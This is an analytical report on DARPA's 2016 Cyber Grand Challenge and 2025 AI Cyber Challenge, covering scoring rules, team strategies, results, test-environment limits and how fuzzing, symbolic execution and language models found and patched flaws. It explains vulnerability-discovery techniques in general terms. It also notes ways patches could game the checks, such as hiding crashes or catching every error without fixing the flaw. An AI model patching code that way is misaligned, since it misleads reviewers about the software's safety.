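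Rules like these are hard to enforce with a script, so the organisers planned further reviews after the round. Unlike in the Cyber Grand Challenge, people could take part in these reviews. Even with these safeguards, some wrong patches passed every automatic check.

### How the rules shaped the teams' strategies

All seven teams submitted proofs of vulnerability as soon as they had them. Repeating a proof did not reduce accuracy, but only the last one submitted for a flaw scored, so a late duplicate lost some of its time value. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, based on interviews with the finalists, describes how the company's system, Buttercup, tested new proofs against existing patches and submitted ones that might break rivals' patches. A team whose patch failed would lose the patch's points and some accuracy. This tactic also helped the organisers, because only an input that crashed the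 program could defeat a patch.

Teams chose between certainty and coverage when judging reports. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and the Texas A&M team all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain answered "correct" if they had a proof that matched the report or, in the Texas team's case, if a language model judged the report to be true. They never answered "incorrect", so they could not score on the five false reports. The university teams Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug mainly asked a language model for a verdict and answered either "correct" or "incorrect". They judged 9 and 10 of the 13 reports correctly. A verdict was worth only 1 point at most.

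Bundles mattered far more, earning Team Atlanta 136 of its 393 points. All the teams generated patches from their own proofs, so they usually knew which patch belonged to which proof. Zhang and colleagues found that 91 of the 99 scored bundles were correct, and that bad patches caused seven of the eight failures. Trail of Bits (2025) credits accurate bundling for its second place, and all 19 of its scored bundles were correct.

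Patches required the most strategy, because a team did not know whether a patch would survive its rivals' attacks until the challenge closed. Most teams therefore tested their patches against a larger set of their own proofs before submitting them. Four teams also calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all their proofs, to avoid submitting two patches for the same flaw. Shellphish waited at least an hour before submitting, in case it found a smaller set. In a 24-hour challenge, waiting an hour would reduce each patch's score by an eighth of a point.

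The 42-b3yond-6ug team built "super patches", each meant to repair several flaws at once. These reduced the risk of an inaccurate submission, but a patch that repaired two flaws earned at most 6 points, half the maximum for two separate patches. The final was a poor test of the idea because a software bug made the team lose most of its patch points.

Teams disagreed most about whether to submit patches without a proof. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never did, and Team Atlanta disabled the feature before the final to protect its accuracy. Others submitted these speculative patches, but late and in limited numbers. The Minneapolis team Lacrosse held them until 30 minutes before the deadline, when a patch was worth little more than half its original value. The Texas team waited until halfway through a challenge. Theori waited at least 45 minutes and considered how well its proof-based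 patches had done. Trail of Bits reports that Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof.

Only about 20 of Theori's 63 counted patches earned credit, but the accuracy factor reduced its score by only 7.2%, or 16.3 points, partly because the bad submissions were concentrated in a few challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Theori's system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates, so speculative patches may not have caused the whole loss. Without accuracy penalties, Theori would have had 227 points and Trail of Bits 220. After the penalties, Theori finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits in third place, which paid $1.5 million less than second.

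## What did the machines achieve?

The seven machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final proved flaws in about a quarter of the programs they received, but only two beat the score that a machine doing nothing would have earned. In 2025, the seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge together found 86% of the flaws planted in much larger, real software and repaired 68%, though no single system found more than about two thirds of the planted flaws.

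### The 2016 final

Mayhem won with 270,042 points. DARPA (2016) confirmed first and second place the next morning, but its verification team took until 7 August to settle third. The table shows the totals in the scoring data that fuzyll (2016) analysed, along with the total for a hypothetical machine that joins the game and does nothing.

| System | Team | Points | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
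| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | +11,542 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | +3,536 |
| *Idle machine* | *hypothetical* | *258,500* | |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | −4,048 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | −6,741 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | −10,966 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | −12,063 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | −22,252 |

For each program in each round, fuzyll gave the idle machine 100 points if anyone's attack on that program had worked against any competitor, and 200 points otherwise. On that basis, the idle machine would have finished third and won $750,000. As fuzyll acknowledges, some attacks may have failed only because every real machine had already patched the flaw, and those attacks would have worked on an idle one. If this had happened in 41 more cases, the idle machine would have dropped to fourth.

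The idle machine did well because successful attacks were rare. The machines defended 1,422 program-rounds (one program in one round), and fuzyll's totals imply that an attack worked in only 259 of them, or 18%. In the other 82%, no machine could outscore one that left its program alone.

*Re* (Auto, 2017), a reply on the Dailydave mailing list, quotes a tally by Chris Eagle, who helped design the scoring. Competitors proved flaws in 20 of the final's 82 programs, and at least five of those 20 had a flaw that the organisers had not intended. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, a long-known kind of memory error. Eagle saw only one legitimate attack on the heap, the memory that a program hands out on request, and noted that every program managed its heap with custom code the machines had never seen. Competitors had done much better in the qualifying event, finding flaws in at least 99 of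 131 programs, according to *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (LegitBS, 2016), from the group that ran DEF CON's capture-the-flag game. The final's stricter standard for a proof of vulnerability probably explains much of the difference.

The machines were better at repairing re-creations of famous flaws. Dark Reading reports that six of the seven patched the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a 2003 worm that took out 75,000 systems in under ten minutes. Six also produced a proof of vulnerability for that flaw. Six patched Heartbleed, but only one produced a proof of vulnerability for it. The other five may have used general protections instead of finding the flaw.

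Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds. According to fuzyll, it was taking too long to receive data, while Dark Reading describes a crash. Mayhem still won because it had built its lead early. Adding up fuzyll's round-by-round scores puts it about 11,700 points ahead of the idle machine after 30 rounds, and no further ahead at the end. Xandra gained only about 1,700 points on Mayhem during the final 30 rounds.

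Two other machines lost places in the ranking because their scores collapsed for a few rounds. Rubeus scored 744, 1,002 and 1,353 in three consecutive rounds, when the idle machine would have scored 2,800 in each. It lost about 5,300 points this way and finished 2,693 behind third place. Mechanical Phish lost about 4,900 points over three rounds and would otherwise have beaten the idle machine. The most likely cause is that the machines replaced many programs at once, since each replacement took a service offline for a round, but faulty replacements may also have contributed. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), Shellphish's own account, explains that during the final the team's system checked only that a repaired program did not crash on a few short inputs, such as the letter "B" or some blank lines.

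The scores also don't show how good some machines were at particular tasks. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* claims that Mechanical Phish carried out the most successful attacks and that rivals exploited fewer of its programs than anyone else's, and attributes its lost points to game strategy. *Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong, 2018) ranks Xandra first for security, second for availability and fourth for attacks. Both accounts can be true if Shellphish counted programs, because the official security score counted rounds.

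After its win, Mayhem played against 14 human teams in DEF CON's capture-the-flag game, which used the Cyber Grand Challenge format that year. Mike Walker predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking". Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, 1,321 behind the next team. The winners, PPP, had 113,555. LegitBS recalculated these scores after discovering that its system had not rerun attacks in later rounds as promised. It also says that Mayhem was ahead of human teams many times during the game. Mayhem's total was 63% of PPP's, but this probably overstates how close it came, because the format gave points even to a machine that did nothing.

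### The 2025 final

Results in the AI Cyber Challenge improved a great deal between the semifinal and the final. The percentages in this table are shares of all the planted flaws, except in the fourth row.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
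| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Many press reports give lower figures for the final, 77% found and 61% patched. These percentages are based on a total of 70 planted flaws, which the programme manager, Carney, showed on slides at the awards ceremony, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, but the numbers of flaws found and patched did not change.

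In the final, teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 identified. DARPA's corrected announcement still confuses the two shares by saying that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". The semifinal figure of 25% is also a share of all planted flaws. Teams patched 68% of the flaws they found in the semifinal and 80% in the final, so most of the progress was in finding flaws. The two rounds are not strictly comparable, because the final used more projects, gave teams larger budgets, and no longer required them to prove a flaw before patching it.

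The 54 flaws are also the combined total of seven systems that often found the same ones. Team Atlanta, the winner, submitted 43 accurate proofs of vulnerability and 31 accurate patches, according to the study by Zhang and colleagues. Some of these may have concerned real flaws instead of planted ones, so the best system alone found at most 68% of the planted flaws and patched at most 49%.

Counts of the real, previously unknown flaws that the systems found also differ. On the day of the awards, DARPA counted 18 flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches. Carney's slides show that all 11 patches were for Java and that teams wrote three of them without a proof of vulnerability. Maintainers had independently found and patched one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the full competition database, count 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. They do not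 explain the difference. DARPA made its count before disclosure to the maintainers was complete, so the later figure is probably better. Both sources report that every team found at least one real flaw.

DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per "competition task", which it compared with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney defines this as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle, so it is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent about $359,000 between them, which implies about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures imply only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates. DARPA may have included duplicates, since the team Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw.

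A more useful measure is each team's total spending divided by its number of accurate patches, which was about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These figures include the cost of finding the flaws. They are still cheap next to the larger bounties, but they leave out the two years spent building the systems. The 45-minute average likewise covers only submitted patches, and 20 of the planted flaws never received a successful patch.

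### Why the scores were so far apart

| Team | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Points for bundles | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 136.2 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 65.1 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 49.8 | $31,800 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 26.4 | $75,400 |
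| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 25.3 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 11.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | $7,800 |

These figures are from Zhang and colleagues. The remaining points came from verdicts on reports. Carney's slides leave out the accuracy penalty, so they show higher category totals for some teams.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability, meaning whether a system kept working for the full 143 hours. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Team Atlanta scored in all of them. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. A challenge based on Wireshark, which has 47 harnesses, probably triggered this. The compiled harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes each, or roughly a terabyte in total,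 enough to crash a system that did not manage its disk space. Theori's system was also still working on first-phase challenges during the third phase. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered.

Teams that stayed active had problems too. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for finding flaws, but a bug in its patch submissions dropped it to sixth. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly. Even the winning system failed without warning on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

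Team Atlanta had nearly entered with a worse fault. According to its account of the final, one line of code made the system skip any file with "fuzz" in its path, to keep it from patching harnesses. Hours before the deadline, a test showed that the organisers had put the prefix "ossfuzz" on project names, so the system could have skipped every file. None of the projects in the final turned out to use the prefix, but the team could not have known that. The team names robustness as its top priority. It built three bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible, so that if one failed the others would carry on.

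The evidence for the stability explanation is good but incomplete. Teams chose which records of their systems' activity to send to the organisers, and Zhang and colleagues call their explanations for individual failures hypotheses. They also warn that a low score could reflect an outage, a strategic choice or a lack of ability.

To separate ability from reliability, they tested ordinary techniques on the 63 planted flaws in the laboratory. A standard fuzzing setup, run three times with 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness, found 34 of the flaws. They then gave two general-purpose repair agents a working proof of vulnerability for every flaw. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model also available to the competitors. Together the agents correctly patched 36 flaws, including nine of the 20 that no team had patched in the contest. This took about $340 in language-model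 fees and two weeks of expert checking.

From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying these techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. This is an estimate, since they never ran such a system under contest conditions, but a rough calculation suggests it is plausible if the system was fast. Suppose the system found the 34 flaws, patched 19 of them (the agents' overall success rate), and bundled each patch with its proof. If it submitted everything a quarter of the way through each challenge, it would earn about 226 points before penalties, slightly more than Trail of Bits. If it submitted everything halfway through, it would earn about 194 and finish fourth.

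Members of Team Atlanta led the study, and its fuzzing setup and one of its two repair agents came from their system. This could have biased the choice of techniques, although the finding is unflattering to the winners because it attributes much of their lead to their rivals' breakdowns. The study also found that the competing systems together detected 22 flaws that the fuzzing setup missed and correctly patched 16 that neither repair agent fixed.

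### Progress and adoption since August 2025

By early 2026, newer language models were much better at security work than those used in the systems that produced the 2025 results. Carney's slides list the models each team used most in those systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues point to the "striking performance" of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and of coding agents that Team Atlanta tested on patching.

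They expect that stronger models will allow simpler systems that need less human input. They also expect that models will still produce invented facts and inconsistent answers, so conventional tools such as fuzzers will remain useful alongside them. A contest system rebuilt with the models of late 2026 would therefore probably beat the 2025 figures, though a better model would not necessarily prevent a full disk or a crashed scheduler. Zhang and colleagues suggest using language models to handle unusual build and test setups, which no team had tried.

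Adoption has been slower than the technical progress. Four teams released their systems as open source on the day of the awards, and the other three have since followed. DARPA planned to release the contest's infrastructure and data in October 2025, provided it had first disclosed the real flaws to maintainers. When Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026, that disclosure was still under way and some of the competition data had not been officially released.

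Besides the organisers' $1.4 million in integration prizes, two teams have taken steps to encourage use of their systems. Trail of Bits invited repository owners to get in touch if they wanted to secure their code with Buttercup. Team Atlanta gave $2 million, half its prize, to a Georgia Tech laboratory, partly to keep the team's system searching for flaws in open-source projects.

These offers and investments do not show how many projects use the systems routinely. The main obstacle to routine use is that the teams built their entries for a contest with generous budgets. Team Atlanta's system needed Microsoft's cloud, software for managing a cluster of machines, and paid access to several language models. The team announced a simpler version that would run on a single workstation, and the Georgia Tech laboratory has started OSS-CRS, a project to adapt such systems for ordinary open-source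 development. Zhang and colleagues note that individual developers and small teams need something cheap that runs on one machine. Open-source projects would also have to arrange access to language models and decide how the findings should reach patch reviewers.

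## How much did simplified test environments shape the results?

The machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge analysed small, purpose-written programs on an operating system with only seven system calls. The systems in the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge analysed real projects that people had already set up for automated testing, with harnesses and a standard build process. The 2016 results are therefore weak evidence of how the machines would have performed on ordinary software. The 2025 results are a much better guide, though mainly to projects that have been set up in the same way.

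### An operating system with seven system calls

A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system to do something for it, such as open a file, send data over a network or start a thread, a second sequence of instructions that runs alongside the first. Linux has more than 300 system calls. *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, by members of the Shellphish team, lists only seven for DECREE, the 2016 contest's operating system. They let a program send data, receive data, wait for a connection to be ready, request memory, return memory, get random bytes and stop. A program could not open a file or start a thread. The services were also written for the contest, so a service that imitated a web server had to pass the organisers' tests but never had to work with a real browser.

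These limits made the programs much easier to analyse. A symbolic execution tool needs a description of everything a system call might return. Shellphish had to describe only seven calls, while Linux has hundreds, and one wrong description can make the rest of the analysis wrong. The 2025 competitors didn't have this advantage. Team Atlanta tried two existing symbolic execution tools, SWAT and SymCC, and found that neither could handle large programs without substantial engineering.

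DECREE also helped the organisers get the same scores each time they reran a round. A program could request random data through only one system call, so the organisers could easily supply it from their seeded generator. DECREE had no threads, so the order of a program's instructions did not depend on how the operating system divided up processor time, and it had no files through which one run could affect the next.

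DECREE's missing features also ruled out some cheating. When a Linux program reads forbidden memory, the operating system sends it a signal, and the program can include code that responds by exiting quietly. A "patch" that added such code would hide the crash but leave the flaw in place. Shellphish's members point out that this was impossible in DECREE, which had no signal handling. In the 2025 contest, a competitor could have done something similar by wrapping a Java program in code that catches every error, but DARPA's rules prohibited this, and Team Atlanta designed its patching agents to avoid it.

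DECREE's simplicity made whole types of flaw impossible. It had no files, so it could not have path traversals, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening a file outside the folder it should use. Flaws that depend on the timing of two threads were also impossible. The 2025 organisers planted path traversals, along with command injections, in which a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command.

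The re-creations of famous flaws are weaker evidence than they look for the same reason. Shellphish's machine built attacks that worked every time on 14 of the final's 82 programs. Two of the 14 re-created historical flaws, the one behind the SQL Slammer worm and the crackaddr flaw in the mail server Sendmail. This shows that the machine could work out the logic of the flaws once somebody had rewritten them as small DECREE services, but not that it could have found them inside the original database and mail server. Shellphish's members called the contest's programs "otherwise real(istic)". *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the report on the system that won the 2025 contest, describes the earlier setting as "a contrived computer architecture". The second description seems more accurate for predicting performance on ordinary software.

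### Padding small programs

Many of the contest's services were so small that the availability score, which penalised replacements for using extra memory or processor time, became unreasonably sensitive. Operating systems allocate memory in fixed-size blocks called pages. If a service used only four pages, a repair that added one page increased memory use by 25%, and the final allowed only 5% without penalty. Price and colleagues report that a single extra page could reduce a program's availability score to zero.

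The organisers responded by padding the programs. Their build process embedded a PDF in each program and added code that computed the PDF's checksum, a short number calculated from all its bytes. These additions, which the service didn't need, were meant to increase the program's normal memory and processor use so that a small repair would add only a small percentage.

Suppose the padding increased the service from four pages to 20. A repair that needed one extra page would then increase memory use by exactly 5% and incur no penalty. But a team could also delete the PDF and the checksum code, freeing 16 pages. If it then added a general defence that took up ten pages, the replacement would use 14 pages, still fewer than the original 20. Without the deletion, the same defence would have increased memory use by 50%.

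During testing before the final, teams discovered that many of their replacement programs used significantly less memory and processor time than the originals, even with general defences added. Shellphish's system could encrypt return addresses, which tell a program where to resume after a function ends and which attackers often overwrite. It could also shift the stack by a random amount and clear leftover data from it. Such defences make many attacks fail even if the system hasn't identified the flaw.

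Price and colleagues conclude that limits on resource use cannot force teams to repair individual flaws when the programs are small. The 2016 availability scores are also poor evidence about the resources a defence uses, because defenders could make room for one by deleting a large, useless document from the test programs. Ordinary software rarely contains such padding.

### Real projects with planted flaws

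For the 2025 final, the organisers took 48 scored challenges from 24 OSS-Fuzz projects. They chose software that matters to critical infrastructure or healthcare, and added some projects to OSS-Fuzz themselves. Zhang and colleagues count 14 projects in C and 10 in Java, ranging from libexif, a photo-metadata library with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, with 4.9 million.

Wireshark's size distorts one of the contest's headline figures. DARPA reports that the systems analysed more than 54 million lines of code, but the 24 projects contain fewer than 10 million in total. Wireshark appeared in seven challenges, which add up to about 34 million lines if each appearance is counted separately. The other 41 scored challenges add about 9 million. The rest of DARPA's total may come from challenges that did not count towards the score.

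The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand and modelled them on old flaws that maintainers had already fixed. They did not reuse the old flaws directly because these might have been in a language model's training data, and the model could then have recalled a flaw instead of finding it. This protection weakens once the challenges are public, because developers may train later models on them. Team Atlanta's *Atlantis Infrastructure* (2025) mentions that the team was holding back its own practice challenges until it found a way to keep them out of training data.

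Some of the planted flaws were probably easier than natural ones because they were handwritten. Three were back doors that contained the word "flag", and a system could repair them by deleting the labelled code. Five of the flaws in shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, were the same mistake repeated in one long function. The organisers' notes indicate that they meant most of the flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and the Linux system manager systemd to be easy to find, because they wanted to test patching and the ability to tell flaws apart. Those three projects contained 21 of the 63 planted flaws, so the teams' success in finding 86% of the planted flaws partly reflects the difficulty the organisers chose.

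The challenges based on a proposed code change were also unrepresentative. Changes with a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while changes without one ran from 3,200 lines to more than a million, so anyone who knew this could have told them apart by length alone. Short changes also suited language models, which could read the whole change and reason about it. Of the 22 planted flaws that the systems found and Zhang and colleagues' fuzzing setup missed, 15 were in such changes. This is good evidence that the systems could check a short code change for a flaw, but weaker evidence that they could find flaws anywhere in an old codebase.

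Most of these problems do not apply to the 25 real, previously unknown flaws, but those flaws cannot be used to calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many others the 24 projects contained. For the planted flaws, the organisers knew the total and could calculate the share that each team missed.

### Dependence on existing harnesses

In the 2025 final, a flaw counted only if a system could reach it through a harness. The 24 projects came with 301 harnesses. Some had one, and the traffic-analysis library nDPI had 55. The systems ran without human help, but they depended on the people who had written these harnesses before the contest and had already decided which parts of each program to test and how to call them.

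From the third practice round, the organisers included some challenges without harnesses, which required teams to generate their own. The final's five unscored challenges also lacked harnesses, and included the operating system kernel FreeRTOS and the network library lwIP. Zhang and colleagues say the contest did not cover abilities such as writing harnesses and handling arbitrary build systems. The final's success rates therefore apply only to code that a harness already reaches.

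### How real builds broke the systems

Contest systems failed on real projects in ways that DECREE's uniform programs could not have caused. Zhang and colleagues examined planted flaws that contest systems missed but ordinary fuzzing found in the laboratory, and traced many of the misses to how a project was built or tested.

| Project | What was unusual | Effect on the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Wireshark | Its compiled harnesses took up about 1 terabyte | Some systems probably ran out of disk space or memory |
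| libavif, an image library | One challenge used a testing framework that starts its own fuzzer | Systems failed to start properly |
| PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files | It brought its own copy of the Java fuzzer Jazzer, which replaced the one the systems had installed | Systems failed to start properly |
| systemd | One flaw caused a crash only on the second run | Systems that tried an input once discarded valid proofs of vulnerability |
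| dav1d, a video decoder | One flaw was an integer overflow, which the most common sanitizer does not detect | Only Trail of Bits' system handled it correctly |
| shadowsocks-libev | Five flaws in one function differed only by line number | Some systems treated them as a single flaw |

The systemd failure shows how much DECREE's repeatability had simplified testing. The 2025 organisers ran each input 100 times by default, so they would accept a crash that a competitor's system had missed when it ran the input once.

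Slow builds also restricted repair, because a system has to rebuild the program to test each patch. A complete build of Wireshark took 492 seconds. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw to keep up with dozens of challenges. In one Wireshark challenge, building used up most of that time, and the system failed to patch a flaw that one of its own agents repaired in the laboratory. Even for the web server nginx, testing a patch took more than ten minutes, so the team limited the number of agents it used.

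The repair agents that Zhang and colleagues tested edited the wrong files in Mongoose, a networking library. The project merges its source files into one before compiling, but instructions in the merged file make crash reports point to the originals. The agents changed the originals, so the flaw remained in the merged file.

Teams could not easily anticipate such quirks by building their own tests. Before the final, Team Atlanta prepared more than 50 practice challenges and ran seven full test rounds, three of them organised by DARPA. None exposed the system's faulty check for "fuzz" in file paths, because in every practice project only the harness files had that word in their paths.

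### Moving the systems to other projects

In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven finalists and found the systems "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. Much of the released code still depended on the cloud environment that DARPA had provided for the contest and then shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four of the other teams had since released a version or a guide for running their systems locally.

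Chin and colleagues adapted the three bug-finding parts of Team Atlanta's system to run on a single computer. Assumptions from the contest, such as which tool versions were installed and where files were stored, often failed on other projects. Switching to OSS-Fuzz's official build process solved much of this. Adapting the Java part took about one day, the multi-language part three and the C part more than four. Chin and colleagues kept the main search methods but dropped the symbolic execution components, which were incompatible with many projects and had contributed only 1.7% of the system's results in the contest.

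They then ran the adapted system on eight OSS-Fuzz projects of between 3,000 and 1.96 million lines. Each run lasted 24 hours and used 16 processor cores and at most $50 of language-model credit. The team had planned to use about 1,500 cores for a 12-hour challenge in the final, so each new run used roughly 2% of that planned processor time. They found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. By the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed a fourth, but had not responded to the other six.

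This is encouraging evidence that the techniques work outside the contest at modest cost. But the researchers, several of them members of Team Atlanta, tested only their own system. They did not run a plain fuzzer on the same projects for comparison, so it is hard to tell how many of the ten bugs required the more elaborate techniques. People also reviewed every patch before sending it to the maintainers.

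The adapted system still needs at least one harness per project, and Chin and colleagues describe the lack of harnesses as a key bottleneck in adding new projects. DARPA released SHERPA, a tool for generating harnesses, when it announced the winners. But an automatically generated harness may be badly written and call a function with values that the real program would never pass to it. A crash found that way could be a false alarm, and somebody who understands the program would have to check.

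## Why did fuzzing, symbolic execution and language models prevail over formal proof?

Both contests rewarded inputs that make a program misbehave, which fuzzing, symbolic execution and language models can produce. Neither contest gave points for a safety proof in itself, and none of the seven finalists in the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge built a system around writing one. The contests therefore never compared proof with testing, so it is misleading to say that proof lost. The competitors still used formal tools, mainly the solvers that symbolic execution depends on.

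### How a fuzzer makes progress

Fuzzing dates from the early 1990s, and Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Fuzzing*, describe it as one of the most widely deployed techniques for finding security flaws. Teams in both contests used the coverage-guided kind, which records the parts of the program that each input reaches. It starts with a pool of sample inputs, called seeds, and repeats four steps:

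1. Choose an input from the pool.
2. Change it slightly, for instance by flipping a few bits or inserting a word from a list.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which branches it takes.
4. Save the input as a possible attack if the program crashes, add it to the pool if it reaches new code, and otherwise discard it.

The last step lets the fuzzer build on partial success. Suppose a program checks whether its input begins with the letters P, D and F, one letter at a time. Random guessing would take about 16.8 million attempts on average (256 × 256 × 256). A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input that begins with P, because that input reaches the second check, and then works on the next letter. If it changes only the right byte each time, it needs about 256 attempts per letter, or 768 in all. This does not work on the `lookup` function from the first section, which compares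 the whole key in one step, so a near miss reaches no new code.

Random values cause similar trouble. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by part of the team behind the 2016 runner-up Xandra, describes a practice program that gave each user a random code and accepted no commands until the user sent it back. Recorded sessions were useless as seeds, because on replay the program issued a different code and rejected the old one. The team's fuzzer looked for words that appeared in both the recorded input and the recorded output but not in the new output. It tried replacing them with words from the new output, and kept any replacement that reached new parts of the program. This worked because the fuzzer was fast enough to try thousands of replacements. According to GrammaTech, Xandra performed 1.8 million fuzzing operations per second on 2,400 processor cores.

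### Solving for an input

Symbolic execution can get past a comparison that stops a fuzzer, because a solver finds an input that satisfies it. However, the tool has to follow a separate path for each outcome of a condition. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* gives the example of a program that checks whether a number is at least 10 and then whether it is divisible by 1337. The program has three paths, and the solver returns 1337 for the one where both conditions hold.

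The number of paths can double at every branch that depends on the input. A program that reads 2,000 characters and tests whether each one is a "B" has 2^2000 paths, and no computer could explore them all. If the program crashed whenever exactly one character was a "B", a fuzzer feeding it random bytes would trigger the crash about once in 300 attempts. Many tools therefore use a compromise called concolic execution, which follows the path of one real input and records the branch conditions along it. The tool can then change a condition and use the solver to find an input that takes the other branch.

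Several teams in 2016 combined symbolic execution with fuzzing. Shellphish's tool, Driller, ran a fuzzer until it stopped reaching new code. Driller then traced the fuzzer's inputs and used a solver to find new ones that would take unexplored branches. In the team's example, the fuzzer finds inputs beginning with "X" and "Y" but cannot find the string "CGC_MAGIC". The solver supplies that string, and the fuzzer extends it to "CGC_MAGICY". On 126 programs from the qualifying event, *Driller* (2016) reports finding as many vulnerabilities as the top-scoring team in the same time.

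ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* recounts that the company, which won the Cyber Grand Challenge, put much of its preparation into its symbolic executor. Yet fuzzing found 67% of the bugs its system, Mayhem, discovered, and symbolic execution found 33%. Brumley (2018), who runs the company, cautions in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that these shares count only the final step in finding each bug. The symbolic executor often reached a promising part of the code and handed it to the fuzzer, which then found the flaw. He concludes that looking for the single best technique was a mistake.

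### What language models added

Symbolic execution had almost disappeared by 2025. Zhang and colleagues list the methods of all seven finalists, and only Team Atlanta used it, in concolic form. The other teams relied on language models to produce inputs that a fuzzer could not guess. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, by the fourth-place team, FuzzingBrain, lists better integration of symbolic execution as future work.

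Six teams used a language model to help their fuzzers. The model read the harness, worked out the expected input format, and usually wrote a Python script to generate suitable inputs. The teams presumably preferred scripts because a script can compute a length field or compress data exactly, while a model writing the bytes itself may get them wrong. When a fuzzer could not get past a branch, several teams also gave a model the surrounding code.

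Five teams had models write attack inputs directly. Four of them first identified suspicious code, often with static analysis tools, and then asked a model for an input that would trigger the suspected flaw. Trail of Bits skipped the first step and had its model judge the code while writing the attack. Most of the systems gave the model the results of running its attempts, and some also let it look up which functions led to the code or use a debugger. Three teams split the job between one agent for reaching the suspicious line and another for causing the crash. All five also passed the inputs, including failed attempts, to their fuzzers, because an input that nearly works is a good seed.

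Teams differed greatly in how much they relied on models. Trail of Bits estimated from an interview that the Texas A&M team generated about 90% of its proofs of vulnerability with language models. The 42-b3yond-6ug team used models only in supporting roles such as writing seeds and spent about $1,100 on them, compared with Team Atlanta's $29,400. 42-b3yond-6ug still came second to Team Atlanta in points for proofs of vulnerability.

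### How far fuzzing went on its own

Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer without a language model in a laboratory test, and their results help explain how a team could do so well with so little AI. The "added by contest systems" column counts flaws that at least one finalist found and the fuzzer missed.

| | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Added by contest systems | Found by neither |
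|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The fuzzer found 75% of the C flaws and 17% of the Java flaws. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did worse on Java because Java programs often expect structured input such as XML, many of the Java flaws made a program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing, and the standard Java seeds were worse. The C result is also inflated, because the organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to find.

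Six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Most were in code changes, where a system could concentrate on a short stretch of code. Others needed input in a strict format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF with an embedded form, or input that still met a condition after the program had decoded or decompressed it. Two of the flaws that no system found, both in curl, required attackers to work backwards through several steps of encryption or bit manipulation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models accumulate errors over such steps and that tools that check each step could help.

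One analysis of the AI Cyber Challenge attributes most of the improvement over plain fuzzing to language models, though it did not test this by removing the models from a system. The main evidence is that the systems of Trail of Bits, Theori and the Texas team, which consisted mostly of ordinary fuzzing plus language models, all found several flaws that fuzzing missed. Better seeds could also explain the improvement, since five finalists had collected seeds before the contest, but Trail of Bits and the Texas team had not. Plain fuzzing might also have found more flaws with a longer run or a different fuzzer.

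### One input or all inputs

The strongest reason for the absence of proof is that finding a flaw and establishing safety are different kinds of claim:

```
flawed:  there is an input on which the program breaks the rule
safe:    on every input, the program keeps the rule
```

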